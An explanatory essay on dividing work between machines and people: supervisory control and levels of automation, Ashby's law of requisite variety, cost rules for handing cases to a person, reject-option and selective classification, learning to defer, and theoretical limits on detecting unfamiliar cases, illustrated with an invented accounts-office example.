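# Human supervision of automated work: machines on routine cases, people on exceptions

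## The division of labour and its basic terms

In much automated work, a machine handles the routine cases and a person handles the exceptions. An autopilot holds the course, while the pilot deals with an engine failure. A program answers customers' common questions, while an employee answers the unusual ones. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, in which a machine does the work while a person plans, monitors and steps in when needed.

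Suppose a program pays an accounts office's suppliers. For each invoice, it looks up the purchase order, compares the two amounts and pays if they agree. If it finds no order, or the amounts differ, it passes the invoice to a clerk, which is called a hand-off. The program can handle invoices that differ in supplier, date and sum, and the amount by which they can differ before it stops performing well is its range of variation. A case outside that range is an exception, whether or not anyone has noticed it. An invoice without an order number is an exception that the program catches. But the program would pay a forged invoice that copies a real order number and the right amount. This is a missed exception, meaning an exception that the machine treats as routine and does not hand off. Missed exceptions are the more harmful kind because no person gets the chance to correct them.

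Coverage is the share of invoices that the program handles without passing them to a person. High coverage alone does not show that the program works well, because a program that paid every invoice it received, valid or not, would have 100% coverage.

### What the supervisor does

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the name "supervisory control" to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. The more intelligent the staff, the less the manager needs to be involved. In the strict sense, the computer also senses the results of its actions and corrects them with only a blanket authorisation. In a looser sense, it may only translate a person's commands into detailed steps or condense data for display. The supervisor may be unable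 to tell which is happening, because everything they see comes through the computer.

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the workshop behind that report, later divided the supervisor's job into six functions, listed in *Automation* as planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. In the accounts office, planning means deciding which invoices the program should pay at all, and programming means writing the matching rule. Someone monitors the payments. When the program keeps rejecting one supplier's invoices, someone diagnoses the cause and intervenes to pay or block them by hand. If the office learns from the episode, it changes the rule. The five-step version in Sheridan and Hennessy's report has no separate step for diagnosis. In that version, monitoring and small adjustments happen almost continuously, while learning feeds back into planning only at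 long intervals. Different people may do these jobs, so the clerk who receives the odd invoices may have no say in the rule that flags them.

How much authority the machine has is a separate matter. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a scale of ten levels of automation. The version below follows the one in Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*

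| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
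| 9 | Acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, disregarding the person |

The scale describes one decision at a time, so a system that sorts its cases has no single level. The accounts program works at level 7 or 8 on invoices that match. On the others, it works between level 1 and level 4, depending on how much help it gives the clerk.

### How much variation a machine can absorb

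The idea of a range of variation has a mathematical root in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes a game between two players, D and R. D stands for disturbances from the world and picks a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R's task is to keep the outcome steady.

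Ashby first assumes that no outcome occurs twice in the same column. Then each new disturbance forces R to change its response, because the old response would now give a different result. With three columns, R can at best hold the outcome constant across three rows. At the fourth row it has to reuse a column, and a second outcome gets in. Nine disturbances against three responses therefore lead to at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the general result is

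V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Under the law of requisite variety, a controller can hold a system steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it meets.

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* also illustrates the law with a puzzle. A butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can serve any of them, since sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B. The whisky suits nobody, so having more responses helps only if they are the right ones. A fourth guest who drank only beer would be an exception however skilled the butler was, because the cellar has no beer.

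Here one bottle serves two guests, which breaks the assumption about columns. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the Principia Cybernetica project's web encyclopedia, raises this kind of case as an objection. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. The objection counts against the slogan that only variety can destroy variety. It counts less against the mathematics, because Ashby extends it to cases where one response produces the same outcome against up to k disturbances, and the minimum then falls by log k. A tortoise's shell is one example, since it protects against many sorts of blow. Another is an accounts office rule that rounds off differences of a few pence, whatever caused them.

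The law is a theorem about tables, and Ashby points out that no new device could overturn it. Having enough responses is necessary for success but not sufficient. The game also makes a generous assumption that matters a great deal for hand-offs: R always sees which row D has picked, just as the butler can see who is at the door. A machine that mistakes Mrs B for Mr A will pour sherry every time, as it would for him. Real machines therefore need to be able to tell cases apart as well as have a stock of responses, and a missed exception is a failure of that ability.

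### Three ways a case can reach a person

Sometimes the designer draws a boundary in advance. The accounts office may send every invoice above a certain sum to the clerk, even if the program could have matched it. Makers of driverless vehicles call this boundary the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. In some workplaces, the work itself almost sets the boundary. Cummings describes driverless mining trucks that shuttle between pick-up and drop-off points so predictably that programmers had to vary their paths to keep them from wearing ruts into the road. The great advantage of a boundary set in advance is that the machine does not have to detect its own limits. But the boundary covers only what the designer thought of, and the designer may have drawn it in the wrong place. Because the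 operational design domain is chosen by the designer, it may not match the range of variation the system can actually handle, so exceptions can occur well inside it.

Alternatively, the machine itself signals that it is stuck. An early industrial example is the power loom that Sakichi Toyoda completed in 1897. A loom that keeps running after a thread breaks weaves damaged cloth. According to Toyota's company history, *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*, this loom stopped automatically when the weft, the crosswise thread carried by the shuttle, broke or ran out. A 1905 model also stopped when a lengthwise warp thread broke. Operators no longer had to watch a loom constantly, so one person could run several. The history draws on the loom's instruction manual, so it is better evidence of the design's purpose than of its performance. Toyota now calls the principle *jidoka*, or autonomation,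 and defines it as preventing defective products by stopping a machine automatically when an abnormality occurs.

The 1905 loom also had a device that kept the warp at constant tension, so fewer threads broke. In Ashby's terms, this device reduced the disturbances, and the halting devices left the remaining ones to a person. The halting devices reacted only to a missing thread, so a sound thread of the wrong colour would have gone into the cloth. Remote assistance, in which a driverless vehicle requests advice from a distant person and continues to drive itself, relies on the same principle, but the detection problem is much harder.

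That leaves the cases that a person notices unprompted. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of a lift operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. Toyota's factories have a formal version of this. A worker who spots a problem presses a call button, an electric board alerts the team leader, and work does not resume until someone has resolved the problem. A person can catch exceptions that no designer foresaw and no sensor registers, but only by watching. Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, already doubted that people could do this, and the report's foreword presented the view that "men are extremely poor monitors of machines" as one that readers might dispute and experiments could settle. Lisanne Bainbridge developed the same worry into a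 famous argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983).

### Who should do what

The 1951 report, a research plan for American air traffic control, included the general question "What should men do and what should machines do?" The report's answer became known as the Fitts list, after the report's editor, the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints all eleven statements. According to the list, people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force precisely, performing repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deduction and computation,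 and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that a designer should give each function to whichever side does it better, which would leave routine tasks to machines and improvisation to people.

Critics objected to comparing people with machines. Fitts himself had doubts, and in 1962 called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that once a person's work becomes comparable to a machine's, a machine can replace the person, so the comparison pushes people out of the system. Jordan and others wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary. In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further and rejected the question of who does what. They argued that a machine can't take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged, because automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones.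 They wanted designers to ask instead how to make the machine work well in a team with people.

The 1951 report itself illustrates the critics' point. It warns that a controller cannot decide well in an emergency without having understood the traffic both at that moment and for a short time before. If a machine has been handling the traffic, the controller may lack this understanding. Dealing with the emergency therefore depends on the routine that came before it, even though the two look like separate cases on paper.

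De Winter and Dodou reply that designers cannot use theories of complementarity to decide whether to automate a given function, and that such theories are hard to test. They defend the list as a description of how work has been allocated, with routine work going to machines, not as a method for allocating it. This modest defence leaves open whether the critics are right about design. A similar complaint about the levels of automation is that they concern who has authority and neglect collaboration. Cummings answers that nobody intended the levels as rigid design rules. They gave engineers a way to picture the available designs and a common language for arguing about them.

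Both replies are compatible with the claim that automating part of a job changes the rest, so the dispute is about how much it changes in a particular workplace. A clerk with an odd invoice can open the supplier's file and take an hour over it, so dividing the work causes little trouble. A pilot may have seconds to grasp a situation that the autopilot has been managing. The objection from interdependence is therefore stronger when a person needs more of the history and needs it sooner.

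People and machines can also divide the work within a single case. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe a remote manipulator whose operator handles the unpredictable parts of a task while the machine handles the well-defined ones. The work was divided in the same way when a US Airways jet landed on the Hudson River in 2009. According to Cummings, the captain chose the river while the aircraft's computers trimmed the plane, calculated the ideal glide speed and adjusted the pitch.

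### Repetitive, easy for people, easy for machines

The word "routine" often covers three properties that don't always occur together: a task may be repetitive (its cases resemble one another), easy for people, or easy for machines. Keeping an aircraft on its heading and altitude is repetitive and easy for an autopilot, but Cummings notes that people struggle to sustain that sort of attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Many drivers find parallel parking hard, though cars could already do it by themselves in 2014. Almost all drivers can easily follow a traffic officer's hand signals, but this was extremely difficult for the driverless cars of 2014 because computer vision handled uncertainty poorly.

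The tasks that are easy for machines also change with time, so a statement about a machine's range of variation needs a date. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues reported that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite machine learning as an example. Fitts and colleagues had expected something of the kind and hedged their list because they could not foresee what later machines would do.

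Machines can handle rare cases as well as routine ones. Sheridan and Hennessy recorded the belief, current in 1984, that people were far better than computers in nonroutine circumstances, partly because engineers could not write down the goals and equations needed. Where engineers could write them down, the machine handled the rare case too. In the nuclear power plants of the time, electronic systems inserted the boron rods and injected coolant in an extreme emergency, while the operators managed milder faults by themselves.

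## When handing a case over pays

Rarity alone cannot settle who should take a case, but a comparison of expected costs can. Suppose the machine would get a particular case wrong with probability p, and the person with probability q. An error costs e, whoever makes it. A hand-off costs h, which covers the person's time and any delay. If the machine keeps the case, the expected cost is p × e. If the person takes it, the expected cost is q × e + h. Handing the case over is cheaper when p × e exceeds q × e + h, or equivalently when

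(p − q) × e > h.

The rule depends on the difference between the machine's error rate and the person's, not on the machine's alone. A machine that gets 40% of a certain kind of case wrong should still keep those cases if the person also gets 40% of them wrong. A small difference can justify a hand-off if errors are expensive. If a hand-off costs 5 and the person's error rate is one percentage point lower, the hand-off is worthwhile once an error costs more than 500.

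### An invented example

In a hypothetical accounts office with 1,000 invoices, a program gets 1% of the 900 ordinary ones wrong. It gets 40% of the 100 unusual ones wrong, while a clerk gets 10% of those wrong. Each error costs 100, and each hand-off to the clerk costs 5.

| Arrangement | Program's errors | Clerk's errors | Hand-offs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program decides everything | 4,900 | 0 | 0 | 4,900 |
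| The clerk takes all 100 unusual invoices | 900 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,400 |
| The program spots only half of the unusual invoices | 2,900 | 500 | 250 | 3,650 |
| The program spots them all, but the clerk now gets 30% wrong | 900 | 3,000 | 500 | 4,400 |

Each unusual invoice passes the test, because handing it over saves an expected (0.40 − 0.10) × 100 = 30, which is 25 more than the hand-off costs. No ordinary invoice passes, because even a clerk who never made a mistake would save only 1 in expected error costs, and the hand-off costs 5. Sending the clerk all 1,000 invoices would cost at least 6,000, which is worse than having no clerk.

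Each missed exception loses a saving of 25, so a program that spots only half of the unusual invoices saves 1,250 of the possible 2,500. With these numbers, a rise in the clerk's error rate to 30% reduces the savings even more, to 5 per hand-off, and at 35% a hand-off saves nothing. The clerk could become this inaccurate by losing practice when the program takes the routine invoices.

By these figures, it is also better for a program to hand over too many invoices than too few. Sending an ordinary invoice to a faultless clerk wastes 4, so catching one more unusual invoice is worth up to six false alarms. This calculation treats h and q as constant, but a clerk with a growing queue may become slower and less careful, which raises both.

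### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for a machine that may either classify a pattern, such as a written character, or reject it. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as a fixed loss of c, the machine should reject whenever its probability of error exceeds c. With c = 0.2, for example, it should answer only when its best answer has at least an 80% chance of being right.

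This is the cost rule, simplified by assuming that handing over a case always costs the same amount, q × e + h. If the invented clerk has a 10% chance of getting any invoice wrong, handing one over costs 0.10 × 100 + 5 = 15, so the program should hand over any invoice with p above 0.15. If the clerk is better at some invoices than others, no single threshold on p is right for all of them.

Chow also found a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Suppose the office lowers its threshold from 16% to 15%. The program now also rejects invoices with a 15% to 16% chance of error, so the office avoids errors on about 15.5% of them. Continuing in small steps down to a threshold of 0% and adding up the avoided errors gives the total error rate. An office could therefore calculate its error rate by counting rejections at each threshold, without checking any answers, if the program's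 probabilities were correct.

A machine's estimated probabilities often contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer and reports better results with it on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds can help if, for example, a machine is overconfident about one class.

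Setting c can be difficult too. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that errors and rejections may be measured in different physical units. An office that cannot put a price on interrupting a clerk may still know that it can tolerate 2% errors, or that the clerk has time for a tenth of the invoices. The paper proves that a fixed rejection cost, a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the machine makes the best prediction it can and rejects cases whose expected loss exceeds a threshold. The strategies differ only in where the threshold is and how they treat cases exactly on it.

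### Coverage against error rate

A machine that can decline cases needs two measures of performance, the share of cases it keeps (its coverage) and its error rate on those cases. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) call this kind of prediction selective classification and study how much coverage a machine must give up to make fewer errors. At full coverage, the invented program has an error rate of 4.9%. If it hands over all the unusual invoices, its coverage drops to 90% and its error rate to 1%. If it spots and hands over only half of them, its coverage is 95% and its error rate is about 3%.

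El-Yaniv and Wiener wanted a system that takes an error limit, such as 2%, and answers as many cases as possible without exceeding it. They concentrated on a limit of zero. A machine can meet this limit by answering only when all the rules that fit its training examples agree. Suppose an office requires a signature on invoices above a certain sum, and its program has to learn the sum from examples. One invoice for £400 needed no signature, and one for £900 did. Any cut-off between the two fits these examples. The program can safely classify invoices up to £400 or from £900 upwards, but it must hand over the ones in between until more examples narrow the gap.

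If the set of candidate rules is finite, the guaranteed maximum share of rejected cases shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other zero-error strategy can have higher coverage. With infinitely many candidate rules, there is no general guarantee. Even for rules that divide cases with a straight line, some distributions of cases force a zero-error machine to reject everything. The proofs also assume that one of the candidate rules is exactly right and that the correct answers contain no randomness, so they do not apply to an office where two clerks might treat identical invoices differently.

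Machines in practice fall short of the best possible trade-off, and Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analysed why. They compared each machine with an imaginary one that makes the same errors but ranks its cases perfectly, rejecting its own mistakes first. If the imaginary machine's accuracy is a at full coverage, it makes no errors at any coverage up to a. At a higher coverage c, its accuracy is a/c. The invented program is right 95.1% of the time, so with perfect ranking it could keep 95.1% of the invoices and get them all right. Its actual error rate at 90% coverage is 1%, because its ranking does not separate the nine ordinary invoices it gets wrong from the other 891.

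Rabanser and Papernot showed that five sources of error together limit the size of this gap. Some cases have no certain answer given the available data. The model may be too simple or may rank its cases badly, and a finite sample adds chance variation. The fifth source includes imperfect training and distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it now receives.

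Their analysis implies that rescaling an overconfident model's confidence figures with one formula does less to close the gap than methods that reorder the cases. Rescaling improves calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, but it rarely changes the order of the cases, so at a given coverage the model rejects almost the same ones as before. An office that hands over the least certain tenth of its invoices needs only the order, but one that uses the cost rule also needs calibration, because it has to compare p with a price.

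### Training the machine for the team

Selective classification measures only the machine's performance. The invented program has an error rate of 1% at 90% coverage whether the clerk gets 10% or 30% of the unusual invoices wrong, but the total cost differs by 2,000. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, which trains the machine to take the person's errors into account. Suppose a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. A reject rule would pass them to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues proved that ordinary rejection is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's loss is the same on every case.

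The model should also keep more of a group's cases if the human decision-maker treats that group unfairly and the model is less biased. Madras and colleagues found that deferral could improve both accuracy and fairness, although they tested it with simulated decision-makers.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a rejector, which chooses between the classifier and the person. When handing a case over carries no penalty and all errors count equally, the best rejector defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. This is the cost rule with h = 0. Adding a penalty for consulting the person makes h positive.

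Training such a pair directly is impractical because the quantity to minimise is a count of errors. A tiny change to one of the model's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, until some case flips and the count jumps, so there is no slope for standard training methods to follow downhill. Engineers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Minimising the substitute could lead to bad decisions, so theorists look for consistent surrogates, for which getting close to the minimum also brings the decisions close to the best possible.

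Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. On each training example, the loss falls as the score for the correct answer rises. If the person got that example right, the loss also falls as the score for deferring rises. If a case has two possible answers, with 60% and 40% chances of being correct, and the person is right 90% of the time, the scores for the two answers and for deferring are in the ratio 60 to 40 to 90 at the surrogate's minimum. Deferring has the highest score, as the cost rule requires.

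Training the classifier together with the rule for handing cases over can produce a classifier that would do badly by itself. In an example by Mozannar and Sontag, the cases form two groups, and the classifier can only separate the answers with a straight line. No straight line works for the larger group, but the person gets every case in it right. A line fitted to all the cases will probably fail in both groups. The best team fits the line to the smaller group and sends the larger group to the person. That line would be a poor choice without the person, because most cases belong to the larger group.

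The example depends on the classifier's limitations. A classifier flexible enough to make the best possible prediction on every case gains nothing from specialising, so the best classifier is the same with or without a person. Joint training should therefore help most when the model is simple or data are scarce. But Mozannar and Sontag's guarantee covers unrestricted models. Later work, recounted by Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), proved that with a restricted set of models, training with the surrogate can miss an error-free solution even when the set contains one. Mao and colleagues constructed surrogates that avoid this fault under mild assumptions, including when there are several experts to choose from.

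### Several experts and limited time

With several experts, the best choice is the one with the lowest expected sum of error cost and fee. Mao and colleagues consider both developers who train the predictor and the routing together and developers who already have a finished predictor and train only the routing. An office that bought its program from a supplier will usually be in the second situation.

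The office may also be able to choose what information an expert receives. A fraud detector, for instance, can request further details of a transaction. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) showed that buying information for a given expert is worthwhile only when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. With that information, an expert who was the worse choice may become the better one.

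Their work also contains a simple example of a surrogate that goes wrong. Suppose expert A has a loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while expert B has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best decision is to use A without extra information. One natural surrogate multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information. A system trained with this surrogate picks B, which gets a value of 0.40 against 0.60 for A, because A's loss with extra information counts against A even though nobody would choose that option.

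People's time is also limited. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) sets a cap on the share of cases in which a system may consult a person and derives the best rule under that cap. The system should consult the person where doing so reduces the expected loss most, and stop when it reaches the cap or when no further consultation would help. If the invented clerk had time for only 50 invoices, the office should send the 50 with the largest difference between p and q, even though all 100 pass the cost test. But the cap applies to an average, so the clerk could still receive 40 unusual invoices in the same hour.

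### People whose ability changes

In the basic theory, q is fixed for a given kind of case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If q rises that much within hours, handing over the same kind of case may be worthwhile at eight o'clock but not at eleven.

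Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that takes account of the time and the person's recent results. They tested it on sequences of 50 images, with simulated people whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. For one annotator, whose accuracy fell sharply after the thirtieth image, a standard deferral system got 90.4% of the images right and the new one got 93.7%. For the other two, the gains were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though with 200 answers per annotator, the smallest could have been due to chance.

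Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the person's answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the simulated person departed from the pattern. Mou and colleagues also describe a different approach by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which models a person's accuracy as a function of accumulated workload and learns when to defer under a limit on coverage.

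The system learns whether the person was right only on the cases it hands over, so if it stops handing cases to a tired clerk, it will not find out that the clerk has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that occasionally picks at random among the available options, while experts come and go and their accuracy changes. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a simple linear scoring rule, the system's expected total loss over T cases exceeds that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight by an amount that grows no faster than T^(2/3). The upper bound on the average excess loss per case therefore halves when the number of cases grows eightfold. The random choices send some cases to the wrong place, which may be tolerable for invoices but not for decisions where a single error is grave.

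### Asking for input without giving up the decision

So far, either the machine or the person has made the whole decision. Pugnana and colleagues showed that this can waste information. Suppose an invoice needs one of four treatments, depending on two yes-or-no facts. The program knows whether a valid order exists, and only the warehouse manager knows whether the goods arrived. Each can narrow the four treatments down to two but then has to guess, so however the office divides the invoices between them, it will get only half right on average. If the manager tells the program whether the goods arrived, the program gets every invoice right.

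Deferral does so badly here because the manager decides without seeing the order. A clerk who could check both the order and the warehouse would also get every invoice right. Asking is therefore most worthwhile, compared with deferring, when the person cannot easily use the machine's information, such as thousands of sensor readings. Asking may also take less of the person's time, since answering one question is often quicker than deciding a case.

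### What the mathematics assumes about p and q

Chow's rule and the proofs by Franc and colleagues assume known probabilities. Learning to defer instead uses training examples, each recording a case, the right answer and the person's answer. Somebody has to establish the right answers, and people have to answer a sample of cases, including some that the machine will later keep. Madras and colleagues suggest that the sample could come from many decision-makers, because people tend to share certain habits of judgment. This makes the data easier to collect but gives a typical q, which may be wrong for a particular clerk.

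The office does not need exact values of p. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, when the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the chance of being right is 88% or 96%. In the invented office, where the threshold is p = 0.15, a program that estimated its error rate on unusual invoices at 20% instead of 40% would still hand them all over. An estimate does harm only when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold, and the harm depends on how far the true value is from the threshold. Keeping an invoice with a true p of 16% costs the office 1 more than handing it over, while keeping one with a true p of 40% costs 25 more.

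The program would estimate p at about 1% for a forged invoice that copies a real order, the same as for a valid one. Whether a machine can estimate p at all for cases unlike its training examples is a separate theoretical problem. Adjusting the threshold does not solve it, because a threshold low enough to catch the forgery would also send the clerk the ordinary invoices.

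## What theory says about a machine knowing its own limits

A machine can estimate its chance of error, p, only from cases it has seen. If a program got 1% of similar invoices wrong in the past, it can reasonably put p at 1% for the next one. But an exception is unlike those past cases, so the program has no record from which to estimate the p that the cost rule requires. Researchers call such cases out-of-distribution because they do not come from the distribution that supplied the training examples. Theorists have asked whether a machine can learn to detect them without having seen any, and what could make up for the missing examples.

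### Learning to detect unfamiliar cases

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem mathematically. The machine trains only on ordinary cases. In use, it has to classify ordinary cases and flag exceptions, which make up an unknown share of the cases it receives. Detection is learnable if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the best rule in a given set of candidates as training examples increase. The same method has to work for every combination of ordinary cases and exceptions under consideration.

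It is hard for a machine to know its own limits because its training data are the same whatever the exceptions turn out to be. If two offices had identical ordinary invoices but different kinds of fraud, a program would be trained on the same examples in both and would learn the same rule.

Suppose forged invoices look exactly like valid ones. If 10% of invoices are forged, paying them all gives an error rate of 10% and flagging them all gives 90%. If 90% are forged, the two figures swap. Flagging half at random gives 50% either way. A method trained only on valid invoices can't learn the share of forgeries, so it can't approach the best rule in both cases, however many invoices it is trained on. Fang and colleagues proved that even a partial overlap between ordinary cases and exceptions makes detection unlearnable if the candidate rules include one that makes no errors on ordinary cases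 and one that flags every exception. When detection is the only task, "accept everything" and "flag everything" meet these conditions.

Detection can be learnable despite overlap if the machine knows the share of exceptions, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. But "learnable" only means that the machine can approach the best available rule, which in the office with 10% forgeries is to pay them all. The unknown share is not the only obstacle. In a longer version of their work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) also proved impossibility results for a measure that does not depend on the share, the chance that the machine ranks a random ordinary case as more familiar than a random exception.

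Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility theorem for exceptions that never coincide with ordinary cases. It has three assumptions:

- For every possible case, at least one candidate rule flags it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different cases a candidate rule can accept.
- The candidate rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that they can divide into two groups in every possible way.

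Straight lines on a sheet of paper, for example, have a VC dimension of three because they can divide three well-placed points in every way, but no set of four. A finite VC dimension normally makes a set of rules learnable, but it is an obstacle in detecting exceptions. Exceptions can lie anywhere that ordinary cases do not, and rules of limited flexibility cannot draw every such boundary. Fang and colleagues found that, when exceptions and ordinary cases do not overlap, standard neural networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that this guarantee has little practical value.

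Garov and Chaudhuri removed the limit on flexibility, allowing any rule, and let the number of examples needed vary from one distribution to another. Detection without overlap was still not learnable in general, because exceptions could fill the spaces between any finite set of ordinary invoices in infinitely many ways.

The result changes if there is a gap between ordinary and exceptional cases. Suppose an office knows that every exceptional invoice differs by more than £50 from every ordinary one. After seeing ordinary invoices for £400 and £430, the program can safely accept anything from £350 to £480 and flag everything else. It never misses an exception, and its false alarms become rarer as it sees more of the ordinary range. Garov and Chaudhuri analysed this method and several other conditions, always assuming that ordinary and exceptional cases don't overlap.

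| What the designer knows, besides no overlap | Do enough examples eventually suffice? | Can the designer fix the number in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | No | No |
| Exceptions lie more than a certain distance away | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary cases lie in a region of limited size |
| The density of ordinary cases, or of exceptions, changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary cases lie in a region of limited size |
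| The ordinary cases fill a region without dents or holes | Not with two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the ordinary cases have a density | Yes | No |

Fang and colleagues also found that detection is learnable when a gap separates ordinary cases from exceptions, given suitable candidate rules. Their examples include telling images of handwritten digits from photographs. Telling two collections of similar photographs apart is harder, and they left open when it is feasible. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of ordinary cases, they found that detection is learnable if and only if, for each distribution, a single rule is nearly the best both on the ordinary cases and at flagging every set of exceptions that might accompany them.

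These conditions describe the exceptions as well as the ordinary cases, so a designer cannot confirm them from the training data. For example, an office cannot tell from a million valid invoices whether forgeries differ from them by £50.

### "Knows what it knows"

A machine may sometimes know its limits by working out whether the examples so far settle the answer, without having to notice that a case is unfamiliar. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) built a learning framework on this idea in *Knows What It Knows*. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or replies "I don't know" and then observes the outcome. Every answer must be accurate to within a set margin, and a single answer outside it makes the whole run a failure. The probability of failure and the total number of "I don't know" replies must each stay below a set limit. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases,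 so it holds under any distribution shift.

One of their examples is a bar whose owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner does not know who either is. With four patrons, A, B, C and D, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Suppose only A and B come and a fight breaks out. The instigator must be A or B and the peacemaker C or D, which leaves four pairs. If only C and D come the next evening, all four pairs imply peace, so the learner can predict peace even though it has never seen this group. If A comes alone, the pairs imply different outcomes, so the learner replies "I don't know" and observes what happens.

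Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one pair, so the learner gives this reply at most 11 times. With ten patrons the limit is 89, but a learner that only memorised outcomes might need to see all 1,024 possible groups. El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error classifier also answers only when all the remaining rules agree, but its coverage guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones.

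Li and colleagues also describe how a wrong estimate can go uncorrected. A traveller repeatedly chooses between routes whose costs are unknown at first. The traveller takes one that costs 13. A standard estimate that fits the observed costs perfectly puts another route at 14, so the traveller never tries it, although it costs 12. A "knows what it knows" learner would calculate that the observations do not determine the other route's cost, and would try it.

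The guarantee of accuracy assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. If two patrons in the bar started fights, the true rule could be excluded from the start, and the learner could then answer confidently and wrongly. Li and colleagues left this problem open. Caution can also require a very large number of "I don't know" replies. Suppose an invoice is valid only if it passes certain checks from a list of 40, and the learner has to discover which checks matter. A learner that guesses when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that is never allowed to be wrong may need to reply "I don't know" on the order of 2^20 times, or about a million. Randomness also adds to the number of these replies. To estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their method replies "I don't know" about 185 times.

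### Asking a mentor for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proposes a model that allows errors but limits the harm they do. At each step, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for the step is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all the steps. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has only a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of getting through a thousand steps, so a low average risk per step is not enough.

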